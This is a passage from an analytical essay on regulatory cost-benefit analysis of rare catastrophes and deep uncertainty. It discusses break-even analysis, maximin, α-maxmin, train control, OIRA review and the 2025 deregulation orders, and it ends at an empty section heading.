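The Transportation Security Administration, which screens American air passengers, began using full-body scanners in 2008 to find explosives that metal detectors miss. Stewart and Mueller (2011), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, complained that the agency had done no cost-benefit analysis and attempted one themselves. They took a yearly cost of $1.2 billion and an average loss of $26 billion from a bombing, and assumed that scanners would prevent 7.5% of attempts. On these figures, the scanners would be worth their cost only if the chance of an attempt were at least 61.5% a year ($1.2 billion ÷ $26 billion ÷ 7.5%), or more than one attempt every two years. To be 90% certain that the scanners were worth their cost, officials would have to expect between 1.6 and 3.3 attempts a year from US airports alone.

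A federal court ordered TSA in 2011 to let the public comment on its airport body scanners. Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013), in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, told the agency that the scanners fell far short of justifying their costs. TSA added a break-even analysis to its final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), which reports that the scanners must prevent one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years to break even, depending on the size of the aircraft.

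TSA's figures look much more favourable than one attempt every two years because TSA counted attacks that the scanners prevent, whereas Stewart and Mueller counted attempts, most of which would fail anyway. Converted to TSA's measure, Stewart and Mueller's figure requires the scanners to prevent one attack every 22 years, which is within TSA's range.

The agreement is partly a coincidence. TSA put the scanners' cost at only $205 million a year, for 793 machines instead of a planned 1,800. It also counted only the direct costs of an attack, which its figures imply are about $1 billion to $5 billion, and left out the wider damage to the economy. With TSA's cost and Stewart and Mueller's loss estimate of $26 billion, the scanners would break even by preventing just one attack every 127 years. Readers cannot tell from the final figure alone which assumptions produced it, so an agency should publish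 the cost, loss and effectiveness separately.

Break-even analysis fails when the possible benefits range from nothing to an enormous sum and nobody can narrow the range. Sunstein gives the example of a technology whose costs and benefits might each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion. Officials can calculate how likely a disaster would have to be to justify a ban, but if they have no idea whether the actual chance is higher or lower, they need another method.

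### Waiting for better information

Officials can sometimes put off the decision until they know more. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells agencies to consider this when they lack data, and warns that delay has costs too. Waiting is most valuable when the effects of acting now would be irreversible.

Suppose a dam would bring a net gain of $50 million, unless the valley contains a rare plant with medical uses, in which case flooding it would cause a net loss of $200 million. A survey would settle the question but would cost $5 million, including the cost of delay. The survey is worthwhile if the chance of finding the plant is above 2.5%, because 2.5% of $200 million is $5 million. If engineers could later drain the valley and replant it, limiting the net loss to $20 million, the chance would have to be above 25% to justify the survey. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit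 of keeping a choice open.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, bases a rule for regulators on this idea. When a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later. But irreversibility is hard to define, because every loss is irreversible in the sense that time doesn't run backwards, as Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility*. Precautions can be irreversible too. A company that installs expensive filters cannot get its money back if the pollutant turns out to be harmless, so option value can favour delaying a regulation as well as a project such as a dam.

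Knowing the point at which damage becomes sudden or permanent can be very valuable. The legal scholar Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, cites an estimate that early knowledge of such climate thresholds could be worth as much as 3% of the world's yearly output. But an agency that waits must compare this value with the harm done in the meantime, which may be large in an epidemic. Sunstein notes that the missing information that makes waiting attractive also makes the harm from waiting hard to calculate. Opponents of a rule can exploit this by always asking for one more study. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that vague calls for better evidence on AI could "muddy the waters and stymie policy action". An agency can guard against such delay by saying in advance what it expects to learn and when it will decide.

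### Maximin

If waiting is too dangerous, officials can ignore probabilities and compare worst cases. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls used it in his theory of justice but thought it suited only special circumstances. He named three conditions, as Sunstein recounts:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
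- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a principle for regulation. He imagined a choice between two gambles, one that leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and another that leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, most people would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot. Gardiner argued that governments face a similar choice over climate change, because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions.

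Gardiner added that officials should consider only realistic threats, since otherwise they would have to guard against anything a person could imagine. This restriction is sensible, but it requires a rough judgment of probability, because calling a threat unrealistic means that it is too unlikely to matter. A Lawfare article that recommends maximin for AI similarly applies the rule only to a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. Maximin therefore still requires some information, though possibly less than break-even analysis does.

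The mildest objection Sunstein considers is that the rule is trivial when Rawls's conditions hold, because anyone would give up something of little value to avoid a disaster. A defender can answer that government procedures do not reliably get even this easy case right, because an agency that has no probability for a catastrophe may assign no value to preventing it.

However, precautions against catastrophe usually require substantial sacrifices. Rapid cuts in emissions could raise energy prices and increase poverty. Banning a new technology may forfeit large improvements in health and income. In such cases Rawls's second condition is not met, and a defender of maximin has to argue that avoiding the worst case is worth the sacrifice. Gardiner makes this kind of argument in claiming that the cost of stabilising emissions is manageable, but the claim concerns the size of the cost, which maximin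 alone ignores.

The economist Richard Musgrave and others objected that only a person with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Such a person would give up a 99.9999% chance of great wealth to avoid a 0.0001% chance of ruin. Sunstein thinks this objection does not apply to deep uncertainty, because the example uses probabilities that are unavailable there. But he accepts that the objection has force under bounded uncertainty. If experts know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, a rule that ignores how small these numbers are repeats the error of probability neglect.

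The most damaging objection to maximin concerns a society that faces many dangers at once. A society might face ten possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities and ten lesser harms, some of them 90% likely. If it applies maximin to each catastrophe separately, it may spend everything on the first and have nothing left for the rest. A defender can reply that officials should apply the rule to the whole budget, whose worst outcome includes poverty and the catastrophes left without protection. This avoids spending everything on one catastrophe, but the rule still gives no weight to lesser harms that are almost certain to happen.

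Past uses of maximin are also a reason for caution. The philosopher Jon Elster recommended it for nuclear power in 1983, and Gardiner later recommended it for genetically modified crops. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. A precaution can also have a terrible worst case.

Under Sunstein's version of the rule, officials consider how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. They can often judge both without probabilities. Suppose that allowing a new technology would at best bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst cost $10 million. Under maximin, officials would ban it, because a ban carries no such loss. Sunstein would allow it, because the possible gain is 200 times the possible loss. If the worst case were a catastrophe and the best case only slightly better than a ban, he would choose the ban.

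### How Sunstein came to accept maximin

Sunstein began as a critic of precaution. In *Probability Neglect*, he treated attention to the worst case as a mistake that regulators should correct. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepted a weak form of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. He objected to stronger forms because regulation creates risks of its own, so a principle that forbids every risky step forbids both regulating and not regulating. By the middle of the decade he had accepted an exception. The Catholic magazine *America* reported in a critical review of his book on fear that he recommended an "anti-catastrophe principle" alongside cost-benefit analysis.

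The 2006 article on irreversible and catastrophic harm developed this into the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which calls for special precautions against the worst cases. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three grounds for it: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected cost of a catastrophic loss, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and help only in the distant future, and some hazards involve uncertainty instead of risk. Only the third ground requires more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis done well.

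Farber describes several versions of the principle, from weak to strong. Under the weakest, regulators should consider even highly unlikely catastrophes. Under a stronger version, they should buy a margin of safety, as people buy insurance, with the size of the margin depending on its price. Under the strongest, they should identify the worst case and try to eliminate it, but Sunstein thought this made sense only sometimes.

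Sunstein (2020) was still wary 14 years later. In *Maximin*, he called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it would probably make people worse off, but found it attractive under four conditions. One was that the worst cases were very bad and not improbable, in which case cost-benefit analysis might well recommend the same thing. The 2024 paper goes further, defending strong protective measures when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be unwise. It concludes that "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it". Sunstein also describes its closing paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists.

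Sunstein's exception for unknown probabilities leaves much of his earlier position intact, because he still wants officials to use probabilities when they have them and to count the costs of a precaution when they do not. But the exception could undermine his effort to limit fear-driven regulation. Frightened people tend to ignore probabilities, and an official who shares their fear can now justify doing the same by claiming that the probability is unknown. The exception is safe only if someone other than that official checks the claim.

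### Reporting scenarios in place of one average

Farber's proposals would make such a check easier by requiring agencies to show what they do not know. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, which US agencies now follow again, tells them to present several scenarios when they cannot judge the probabilities. Farber objects that it does not tell them how to construct the scenarios or use them. Averaging the scenarios would require giving each one a weight, and made-up weights would hide the uncertainty that officials most need to see.

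Suppose a coastal city must choose a sea wall without knowing how far the sea will rise. The table shows the total cost of each choice, including any flood damage and later building work.

| Choice | Small rise | Moderate rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | $1 billion | $5 billion | $31 billion |
| Wall that the city can raise later | $3 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| High wall | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

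Under maximin, the city would choose the high wall because its worst-case cost is the lowest. But compared with the adjustable wall, the high wall would cost $7 billion more if the sea rose only a little and save $2 billion if it rose a lot.

Farber prefers α-maxmin, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. The weight on the worst case, α, measures how pessimistic the decision-maker is. With α at 0.6, the weighted average for the adjustable wall is 0.6 × $12 billion plus 0.4 × $3 billion, or $8.4 billion, which is lower than the $10 billion for the high wall and $19 billion for the low one. The adjustable wall remains the best choice for any α between about 0.1 and 0.78. Officials only have to decide what best and worst cases are worth considering and how pessimistic to be. Farber likes this because elected officials and the public can understand these choices, whereas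 technical analysis often conceals the value judgments.

The method does not specify α, so an agency could choose a value that produces the answer it wants, much as each side in the arsenic dispute could choose its assumptions. Stating the value at which the decision changes, 0.78 here, makes this harder. Extreme outcomes can also dominate the weighted average. If the worst case of a technology is a loss of $900 billion and the best case is a gain of $2 billion, an agency using α-maxmin would ban it unless α is below about 0.2%.

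Robust decision making, a method from the RAND research organisation, looks for a plan that does reasonably well in almost any future. The adjustable wall is robust because it never costs over $2 billion more than the cheapest choice. In practice, analysts use a computer to test each plan against hundreds to hundreds of thousands of sets of assumptions. They identify the conditions in which a plan fails, redesign it and run the tests again. Another approach, the safe minimum standard, rules out any option that could cross a dangerous threshold and then compares the rest. Farber does not claim that any of these methods is best, and says that decision science has not reached a consensus.

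He also drafted new instructions for agencies, which appear in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty*. An agency that cannot quantify how likely an outcome is would have to say so, explain why the outcome matters to the rule, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects using generally accepted methods. It would have to cover catastrophes even if their probability seemed low, as long as the analysis had credible scientific support and was not "pure conjecture". At a minimum, it would describe alternative scenarios and explain how it chose them.

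Farber adapted much of this wording from federal guidelines on environmental impact statements, because agencies and courts already knew how to apply it. Requiring credible evidence could exclude a real danger that scientists have barely studied. Phillips-Robins's recommendation to require a plausible argument has the same drawback.

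## Finding where review can act and what it has changed

Farber's instructions would improve agencies' analyses of catastrophes, but an analysis can change a rule only if officials read it while they are still free to decide. A measure prompted by fear often starts in Congress. An agency then puts the required rule on its agenda and drafts it, OIRA reviews the draft, and opponents may challenge the final version in court. Cost-benefit analysis has the least influence at the start, when legislators are responding to frightened voters.

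### A mandate that review could not stop

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train ran a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Five weeks later, President George W. Bush signed a law that gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control on main lines that carry passengers or chemicals that are toxic to inhale. This system automatically slows or stops a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast.

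The Federal Railroad Administration, the country's railway safety regulator, had to write the detailed rule. Its *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010) estimated that the system would cost about 20 times what its safety benefits were worth. The table gives the agency's estimates for the first 20 years.

| | At a 3% discount rate ($ billion) | At 7% ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Development and equipment | 4.80 | 4.07 |
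| Maintenance | 8.41 | 5.48 |
| **Total costs** | **13.21** | **9.55** |
| Deaths prevented | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Injuries prevented | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Property damage and other losses prevented | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| **Total safety benefits** | **0.67** | **0.44** |

At the 3% rate, this equals about $890 million a year in costs and $45 million in benefits. The benefits are small because train accidents kill few people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported an average of about ten such deaths a year from 2003 to 2012. Most people who die on American railways are trespassers or hit at road crossings, and train control does not protect them. Even if the system prevented all ten deaths, the benefit at $10 million per statistical life would be about $100 million a year, a ninth of the cost. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013) questions the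 precision of the regulator's estimates, some of which relied on ten-year-old data, but accepts that the costs exceed the benefits.

The regulator thought railroads might save enough on fuel and scheduling to close the gap after 18 years at the 3% rate or 24 years at 7%. GAO was more doubtful because the railroads were adding train control on top of their existing signals, and a system built that way would not produce such savings without further investment.

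A rare disaster could also change the comparison. In 2005, a collision at Graniteville, South Carolina, released about 60 tons of chlorine, and nine people died. Suppose that a similar release in a crowded city could kill 10,000 people, a loss of $100 billion. Train control would then be worth its cost if it prevented one such release about every 120 years. An estimate based on the cost of past accidents would miss that possibility, but the possibility justifies the mandate only if someone can show that such releases are likely enough.

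None of these arguments could have stopped the rule, because Congress had already required it. The White House budget office reviewed it, as GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010) confirms, but agencies must follow a statute even when its costs exceed its benefits. The regulator could save money only on details. For example, it exempted some freight lines with negligible risk or relaxed their requirements, which saved about $142 million, a little over 1% of the total cost.

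The courts had a similarly limited role. In 2010, the railroads' trade association challenged two tests that railroads had to pass before leaving certain tracks unequipped. The regulator settled the case and dropped the tests in 2012. Less track then needed the system, but the mandate remained. Most railroads expected to miss the 2015 deadline, and Congress moved it to the end of 2020. By then, the system was operating on all 57,536 miles of required routes, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2020).

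Panic only partly explains the law passed after the Chatsworth crash. Federal accident investigators had been urging the regulator to consider automatic train control since 1970. A House member introduced the bill in May 2007, and both chambers had passed versions of it before the crash. The disaster sped up a measure that officials were already considering, as Love Canal did with the Superfund law.

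### What happens at the later stages

Cost-benefit analysis had much more influence on train control before Congress acted. In 1994, the regulator told Congress that it could not justify a mandate on safety benefits alone, and it reached the same conclusion in 2004. In the meantime, it spent about $40 million on trials and wrote standards for railroads that wanted to install the system voluntarily. An agency that sets its own agenda can therefore use cost-benefit analysis to reject a measure before anyone drafts a rule.

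However, agencies don't have to choose their agendas this way. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that they respond to courts, Congress, the White House, interest groups and accidents in the news, and that cost-benefit analysis has no formal role in the choice. A frightening event can put a rule on the agenda even if an unrelated rule would save far more lives.

Analysis can have more effect while an agency is still drafting a rule and comparing options, as when the EPA changed its proposed arsenic limit. OIRA reviews the draft rule, but the president has the final say. Stuart Shapiro, a public policy scholar, writes in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that when analysis conflicted with what a president wanted, the president almost always prevailed.

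A court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency has no adequate reason for a choice in its analysis. Judges usually defer to the agency if reasonable people could disagree about that choice. About 30% of the rules challenged in court fail, but most challenges concern procedure or other legal questions, and courts closely examine the cost-benefit analysis in only a small number of cases.

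### How often review changes a rule

Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, reported in 2022 that agencies withdraw about 6% of the rules they send to the office and that it formally returns fewer than 1%. These rates do not measure OIRA's full influence, because most changes come from negotiations between OIRA and agency staff, and an agency may weaken or abandon a rule in advance if it expects OIRA to object. The withdrawals also include some that agencies make for political reasons unrelated to cost-benefit analysis.

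Robert Hahn, who co-wrote the rival arsenic analysis, surveyed the evidence with Paul Tetlock in 2008. They concluded that economic analysis had not had much effect on regulation. It rarely if ever determined an agency's decision, occasionally affected important parts of one, and more often had small effects. One reason is that agencies sometimes write the analysis after settling on the rule. A government lawyer who had worked in two federal departments said cost-benefit analysis was essentially always an afterthought in both.

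OIRA also clears poor analyses when a president wants the rule. During Trump's first term, the analysis behind weaker greenhouse gas limits for cars included a calculation in which lower car prices reduced demand. *Regulatory Review in Anti-Regulatory Times* (Farber 2018) describes other analyses from that period that sharply reversed the Obama administration's findings of large net benefits. New evidence can justify such a reversal, but readers have good reason to check the assumptions when one follows a change of president.

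A 2024 inquiry concluded that cost-benefit analysis would be unlikely, in most cases, to stop a federal rule on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time). If a president cared about the rule, OIRA would probably not weaken it. If the agency's analysis was only a few pages of general discussion, OIRA would have little basis for demanding changes. The inquiry's rough guess was that fewer than 15% of all rules arrive with an analysis good enough to guide their content, though the share might be higher for AI rules. OIRA would have more influence over a narrow technical rule, because analysts can estimate the effects of making it slightly stricter or weaker.

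According to the inquiry, courts would probably also accept a written explanation of benefits that the agency could not quantify. Sunstein has suggested that even a $600 million rule to prevent a financial crisis could survive without a figure for its benefits. But the inquiry relied partly on conversations with a few specialists, and it predated *Loper Bright*, the June 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. That decision does not directly concern cost-benefit analysis, but it may also lead judges to defer less to agencies' estimates of costs and benefits.

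If review seldom stops a rule, as this evidence suggests, it cannot do much to protect against panic, and it is also unlikely to be the main reason that governments neglect catastrophes.

### Decisions to do nothing

Michael Livermore, a legal scholar, argues that governments neglect catastrophes mainly because agencies never propose rules to guard against them. If an agency ignores a danger, OIRA has no draft to review, and usually nobody analyzes the costs and benefits of doing nothing. Better discount rates or treatment of fat tails would not help, because nobody would apply them.

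The law adds to the imbalance. An agency must collect evidence, answer public comments and prepare for lawsuits when it issues a rule, but not when it does nothing. Citizens can petition for a rule, but courts rarely overturn an agency's refusal. Nor do courts strike down a rule because the agency could have done more good by working on another.

This matters more because agencies are not always eager to regulate, so OIRA cannot just block bad proposals and trust agencies to find all the good ones. Some economists expect agencies to favor regulation because officials want larger budgets and more power, but Livermore calls this a caricature. A larger budget does not directly raise an official's pay, and new rules bring controversy. Companies may lobby for rules that burden their competitors, but they also lobby to avoid regulation. Some appointees want to shrink the agencies they run.

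Livermore gives three reasons why catastrophes in particular get little attention:

- **Authority:** Responsibility for pandemics is divided among many federal, state and local bodies. For advanced AI and bioengineering, Livermore wrote in 2022, it was hard to say which agency should even begin to consider the danger.
- **Politics:** Most of the people whom a global catastrophe would harm live abroad or have not been born, so they cannot vote in national elections.
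- **Psychology:** Besides ignoring very small probabilities, people may avoid thinking about terrible outcomes or play down a danger because they dislike the remedy, such as closer government supervision of technology.

Small yearly risks add up over periods much longer than a political career. If an asteroid strike has a 1 in a million chance each year, no politician is likely to see one, but the chance over 50,000 years is about 5%. Livermore accepts that films can also make people more concerned about a catastrophe by making it vivid.

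Jonathan Wiener, who wrote *Risk vs. Risk* with Graham, described a similar problem in 2016 as the "tragedy of the uncommons". In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery, but they can see the damage and learn to limit their use. A catastrophe that has never happened gives them no examples to learn from or remember. Wiener calls the resulting lack of concern the unavailability heuristic, the reverse of the availability heuristic that spread alarm over Love Canal. He adds that people may feel less concern for each victim as the number of victims grows. The threat of punishment is also weak, since a large enough disaster might destroy the courts and governments that would hold anyone responsible.

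People often worry more than experts about a hazard that has just harmed someone, but experts may worry more than the public about a disaster that nobody has lived through. Wiener concludes that the inability to learn from experience is the best argument for taking precautions. He still wants analysts to check those precautions for countervailing risks, which could include another catastrophe.

Livermore also claims that for almost every kind of catastrophe, the US government is failing to take steps whose benefits would justify their costs. This claim is harder to establish than his account of the procedure. Shulman and Thornley's figures support it for pandemics, but their estimate for AI is much more speculative. Train control shows that inaction can also be correct, and that a decision not to regulate can be tested. Congress ordered three reports on it over about a decade, and the regulator's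 analysis supported waiting.

### Giving OIRA a role in setting agendas

OIRA has sometimes tried to start rules itself. Under George W. Bush, its head, John Graham, published about a dozen "prompt letters" asking agencies to consider particular actions. He urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with requiring food labels to list trans fats, and asked the workplace safety agency to look into requiring defibrillators. In other letters he called for weaker regulation, including one in which he asked agencies to review several dozen rules that OIRA considered inefficient.

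Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Barack Obama, led a broader effort. Obama ordered agencies to review their existing rules, and they found several hundred changes they expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore thinks both efforts did some good, but he concedes that they may have taken staff away from more valuable work. The efforts do at least show that OIRA can influence what agencies work on when a president wants it to.

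Livermore's proposed Catastrophic Risk Review would use that power to look for neglected dangers. It would begin with an executive order, and he drafted the main text:

1. OIRA convenes a working group from across the government.
2. Each agency submits a plan for identifying and examining the catastrophic risks within its mandate.
3. The public comments and can suggest risks or remedies.
4. Within 300 days of the order, the working group recommends changes to rules or laws.

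The group could also recommend research funding or changes to cost-benefit methods. After dealing with the backlog, the government would repeat the process regularly. Livermore wants every proposed measure to pass a cost-benefit test. He fears that agencies would see a review based on the precautionary principle as outside OIRA's proper role. He also warns that OIRA's staff are already overworked, so Congress would have to provide more money.

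The proposal would force agencies to explain what they are doing about dangers they now ignore, but it could not compel them or Congress to act. Asking each agency about risks "within its mandate" could also miss hazards that belong to no agency, which are among those that worry Livermore most. The working group or the public would have to raise them. The group would also usually lack reliable probabilities for the cost-benefit test, so for some risks it could do little more than publish a break-even figure and the evidence for it.

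### Ten repeals for each new rule

In 2025, the White House did start using the budget office to control agencies' agendas, but its aim was to reduce regulation. Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed on January 31, requires an agency that proposes or issues a rule to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal. For the 2025 fiscal year, the total cost of new rules, after subtracting savings from repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". For later years, the budget director sets a limit on this cost for each agency. An agency also needs the director's written approval to issue a rule that isn't on the government's published agenda, unless a statute requires the rule. The order does not apply to military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs or immigration functions. It also brought back the 2003 version of Circular A-4.

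Trump justifies the order in the Federal Register's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) by saying that federal rules impose massive costs, hold back growth and innovation, and are often too complicated for ordinary people and businesses to understand. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) likewise presents the order as a way to increase prosperity. The concern behind the order is reasonable. Ordinary review examines rules one at a time, so nobody has to consider their combined burden or remove old rules that no longer work.

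The main objection is that the limit counts costs but not benefits. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* describes how agencies convert the costs of new rules and the savings from repeals into comparable yearly amounts. Under this method, a rule that costs $100 million a year and prevents $1 billion in expected losses uses as much of an agency's allowance as a rule that costs the same and prevents nothing. Small repeals count as savings, but only significant new rules count as costs. OIRA explains that significant rules account for most measurable costs and that it wants to encourage agencies to remove even small burdens.

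The 1993 order still requires agencies to show that a new rule's benefits justify its costs, but Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) argue in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that the new limit has in effect replaced that test. Their criticism is notable because Viscusi has long argued that expensive rules can lead to deaths. Under the new limit, a valuable precaution could fail because the agency has no easy repeals left to offset it. The limit cannot block a rule that a statute requires, so it would not have stopped the train control rule. But it could stop a rule that an agency chose to write against a neglected catastrophe.

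### Faster review of repeals

Executive Order 14219, signed on February 19, 2025, directed agencies to identify existing rules to repeal. Its stated purpose is to concentrate limited enforcement resources on rules that statutes clearly authorise (Federal Register, *Ensuring Lawful Governance*, 2025). The targets include unlawful rules and rules whose costs to business exceed their public benefits, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order on "Ensuring Lawful Governance"*. In April, Trump told agencies to repeal plainly unlawful rules without first seeking public comment.

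OIRA's acting head, Jeffrey Clark, gave agencies more detailed instructions that October in memorandum M-25-36, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*. OIRA would normally review a repeal within 28 days, or 14 if the agency considered the rule unlawful on its face, compared with the usual limit of 90. Clark argued that procedural requirements had made changing regulations too slow, and that no public comment could make an unlawful rule lawful, so waiting for comments would waste time and money. He still urged agencies to do cost-benefit analysis where they had useful data, and allowed longer reviews for complex repeals.

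Shapiro objects that the shorter limits leave OIRA almost no time to examine a repeal's economic effects. He accepts that earlier presidents also ignored inconvenient analyses, but says they at least tried to respect the principle that analysis leads to better rules. Dudley reads the memorandum more favourably in The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025), noting that it encourages agencies to support repeals with thorough analysis and that the courts will decide what is lawful. The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025) notes that the memorandum has no legal force of its own, though it will probably influence agencies and lead to more lawsuits.

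Clark's legal argument is strong when a rule is clearly unlawful, because even large benefits cannot give an agency powers that Congress withheld. But he told agencies to act when they were convinced that a rule was unlawful and had a "reasonably good chance" of winning in court. Agencies will sometimes be wrong, and may then repeal a lawful rule before anyone outside the government can point out what it was preventing.

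Clark also told agencies to give weight to special benefits of deregulation, such as greater private freedom. Stawasz, in *OIRA's Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis*, replies that repealing a rule normally reverses its original costs and benefits. If a rule made products more expensive, the original analysis already counted that as a cost, so counting lower prices and then adding "freedom of choice" counts the same gain twice. For the 2023 fiscal year, OIRA reported at least $49 billion in benefits and at most $19 billion in costs from rules for which agencies had quantified both. Stawasz concludes that repealing those rules would presumably cost society at least 2.6 times as much as it saved. These figures are the agencies' own forecasts, and some may prove wrong, as Clark also notes, but the errors can run in either direction. Another critique, in Notice & Comment, warns that agencies risk losing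 in court if they ignore a rule's benefits or the people who have come to rely on it.

Repealing precautions against rare disasters requires particular care. The savings begin at once, while the added danger may cause no visible harm for decades, so reviewers working quickly could easily approve a repeal that they would reject after a full analysis.

### The turbine rule

In January 2026, the EPA issued a final rule on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines without quantifying its health benefits or giving them a dollar value. Fraas and colleagues call this a substantial departure from the agency's practice over the previous 30 years. The EPA said its estimates were too uncertain because it was unsure how pollution from the turbines would spread, how many people a given amount would harm, and what value to place on preventing an early death. The agency plans to investigate its past methods and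 have outside experts review them before it publishes such estimates again.

Fraas and colleagues reply that the EPA's science advisers had supported its earlier methods for handling these uncertainties. The agency still estimated in dollars what the rule would cost or save businesses, but it described the health effects only in words. Because the final rule was less strict than it might have been, readers could see how much businesses would save but not how many additional deaths or hospital visits to expect.

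The EPA may be right to doubt its estimates, but that is a reason to publish a wide range, as it did for arsenic, rather than no figure. Critics feared that figures would be omitted for rare catastrophes, but the EPA is now omitting them for ordinary air pollution, for which there is far more evidence.

Fraas and colleagues suggest that Congress ask one of its own agencies, such as GAO, to estimate the effects of major rules and repeals. Shapiro also thinks that cost-benefit analysis will survive only outside the executive branch. Independent estimates would let the public see benefits that an agency had left out, but they would not require the agency to consider them.

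## Choosing an expert agency to judge the risk

Stephen Breyer, a federal appeals judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, argued in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle* that the public, Congress and the agencies were pushing one another towards bad priorities. He wanted experts to do more than publish estimates, and argued that a small group of career officials could help break the cycle.

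### Breyer's corps of officials

Breyer complained that agencies focus only on their own mission and so spend heavily on removing the last traces of a hazard, which he called tunnel vision. Zubler (1994), in a review also titled *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, repeats his example of a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. The clean-up had already made the dirt safe for children to eat on 70 days a year. Another $9.3 million raised this to 245 days, although the site was a swamp where no child was likely to eat dirt, and more than half of the volatile chemicals would have evaporated by 2000.

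Breyer also thought that publicity largely determined which hazards agencies worked on. A 1990 study by the EPA's science advisers found that the public worried about industrial pollution of rivers but hardly at all about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. The EPA's experts ranked radon as the greater risk.

Agencies were also inconsistent with one another. A rule on aircraft cabin fires cost about $100,000 per life saved, while one on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion. These figures need the same caution as the tables that Heinzerling criticised. A rule on sewage is a clearer failure. Regulators designed it to save one life every five years, but it encouraged burning waste, which would cause two cancer deaths a year.

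In Breyer's account, public fear and bad regulation reinforce each other. People overestimate a danger, and Congress responds with strict laws. Scientists cannot say exactly how dangerous a low dose is, so regulators rely on assumptions that look arbitrary. People then trust the regulators less and press Congress for even stricter laws. Breyer saw little hope of breaking this circle by educating the public.

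Breyer proposed a new career path in which able civil servants would work in several agencies, and experienced ones would form a small central group to compare hazards and coordinate the government's response. Someone who has worked on both toxic waste and vaccination is more likely to notice that the next $9.3 million would save more lives elsewhere. Career officials also do not face an election after a frightening news story. Breyer hoped that good decisions would gradually earn public trust and so weaken the demand for extreme laws. He pointed to the American military as an elite, insulated organisation that the public trusted.

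The group would resemble OIRA, but with more authority and more scientists. Pierce (2023) revived the plan in *An Expanded Version of OIRA Can Ensure Democratic Accountability*. OIRA has about 45 full-time staff, whose expertise is mainly in economics, and Pierce argues that it sometimes misses a rule's most important costs or benefits because it lacks scientists. He also thinks a permanent team of specialists would make it harder for each new president to reverse the last one's policies without good reason.

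The hope for public trust is the weakest part of the plan, because when an agency prevents a rare disaster, the public sees what the precautions cost but not the disaster they prevented. Ranking hazards by expected deaths could also leave out disasters whose probability no one can defensibly estimate.

### Kuran and Sunstein's safeguards

Kuran and Sunstein wanted informed outsiders to peer-review the evidence behind a proposed rule, because a prompt correction could stop an availability cascade before it produced a law. They think timely, well-publicised reviews might have contained the scares over Love Canal and Alar. They also see advantages in keeping reviewers anonymous, since scientists who fear public hostility may endorse a claim they doubt.

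Kuran and Sunstein also proposed a public website listing hazards with their probabilities or probability ranges. A high-school student could understand the top level, and more expert readers could click through to the details. The site would include opinion surveys, some anonymous and some not, to reveal whether people privately doubted what they said in public. Kuran and Sunstein preferred a private operator because a government one would have more trouble rising above party politics.

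Other proposals would shield officials from sudden public demands. A congressional committee would rank risks and have authority over laws and spending, so that a single frightening event could not set the agenda. A stronger OIRA would set priorities across agencies, investigate alarming claims and make sure that large risks received attention even when the public ignored them. Kuran and Sunstein cited a precedent for this kind of check. Cost-benefit analysis helped defeat a proposal to require small children to fly in their own safety seats by showing that the rule would lead some families to drive instead and would increase deaths overall.

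The website is the least promising of these ideas because even credible reassurance can backfire and, as Kuran and Sunstein concede, many people would never consult the site. Peer review and insulation give officials reasons, time and authority to resist public opinion without having to change it, though Congress can still impose a measure by statute, as it did with train control. But peer review, like Farber's requirement of credible evidence, could also lead officials to ignore a real danger that few scientists have studied.

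### Radiation rules and the charge of excessive fear

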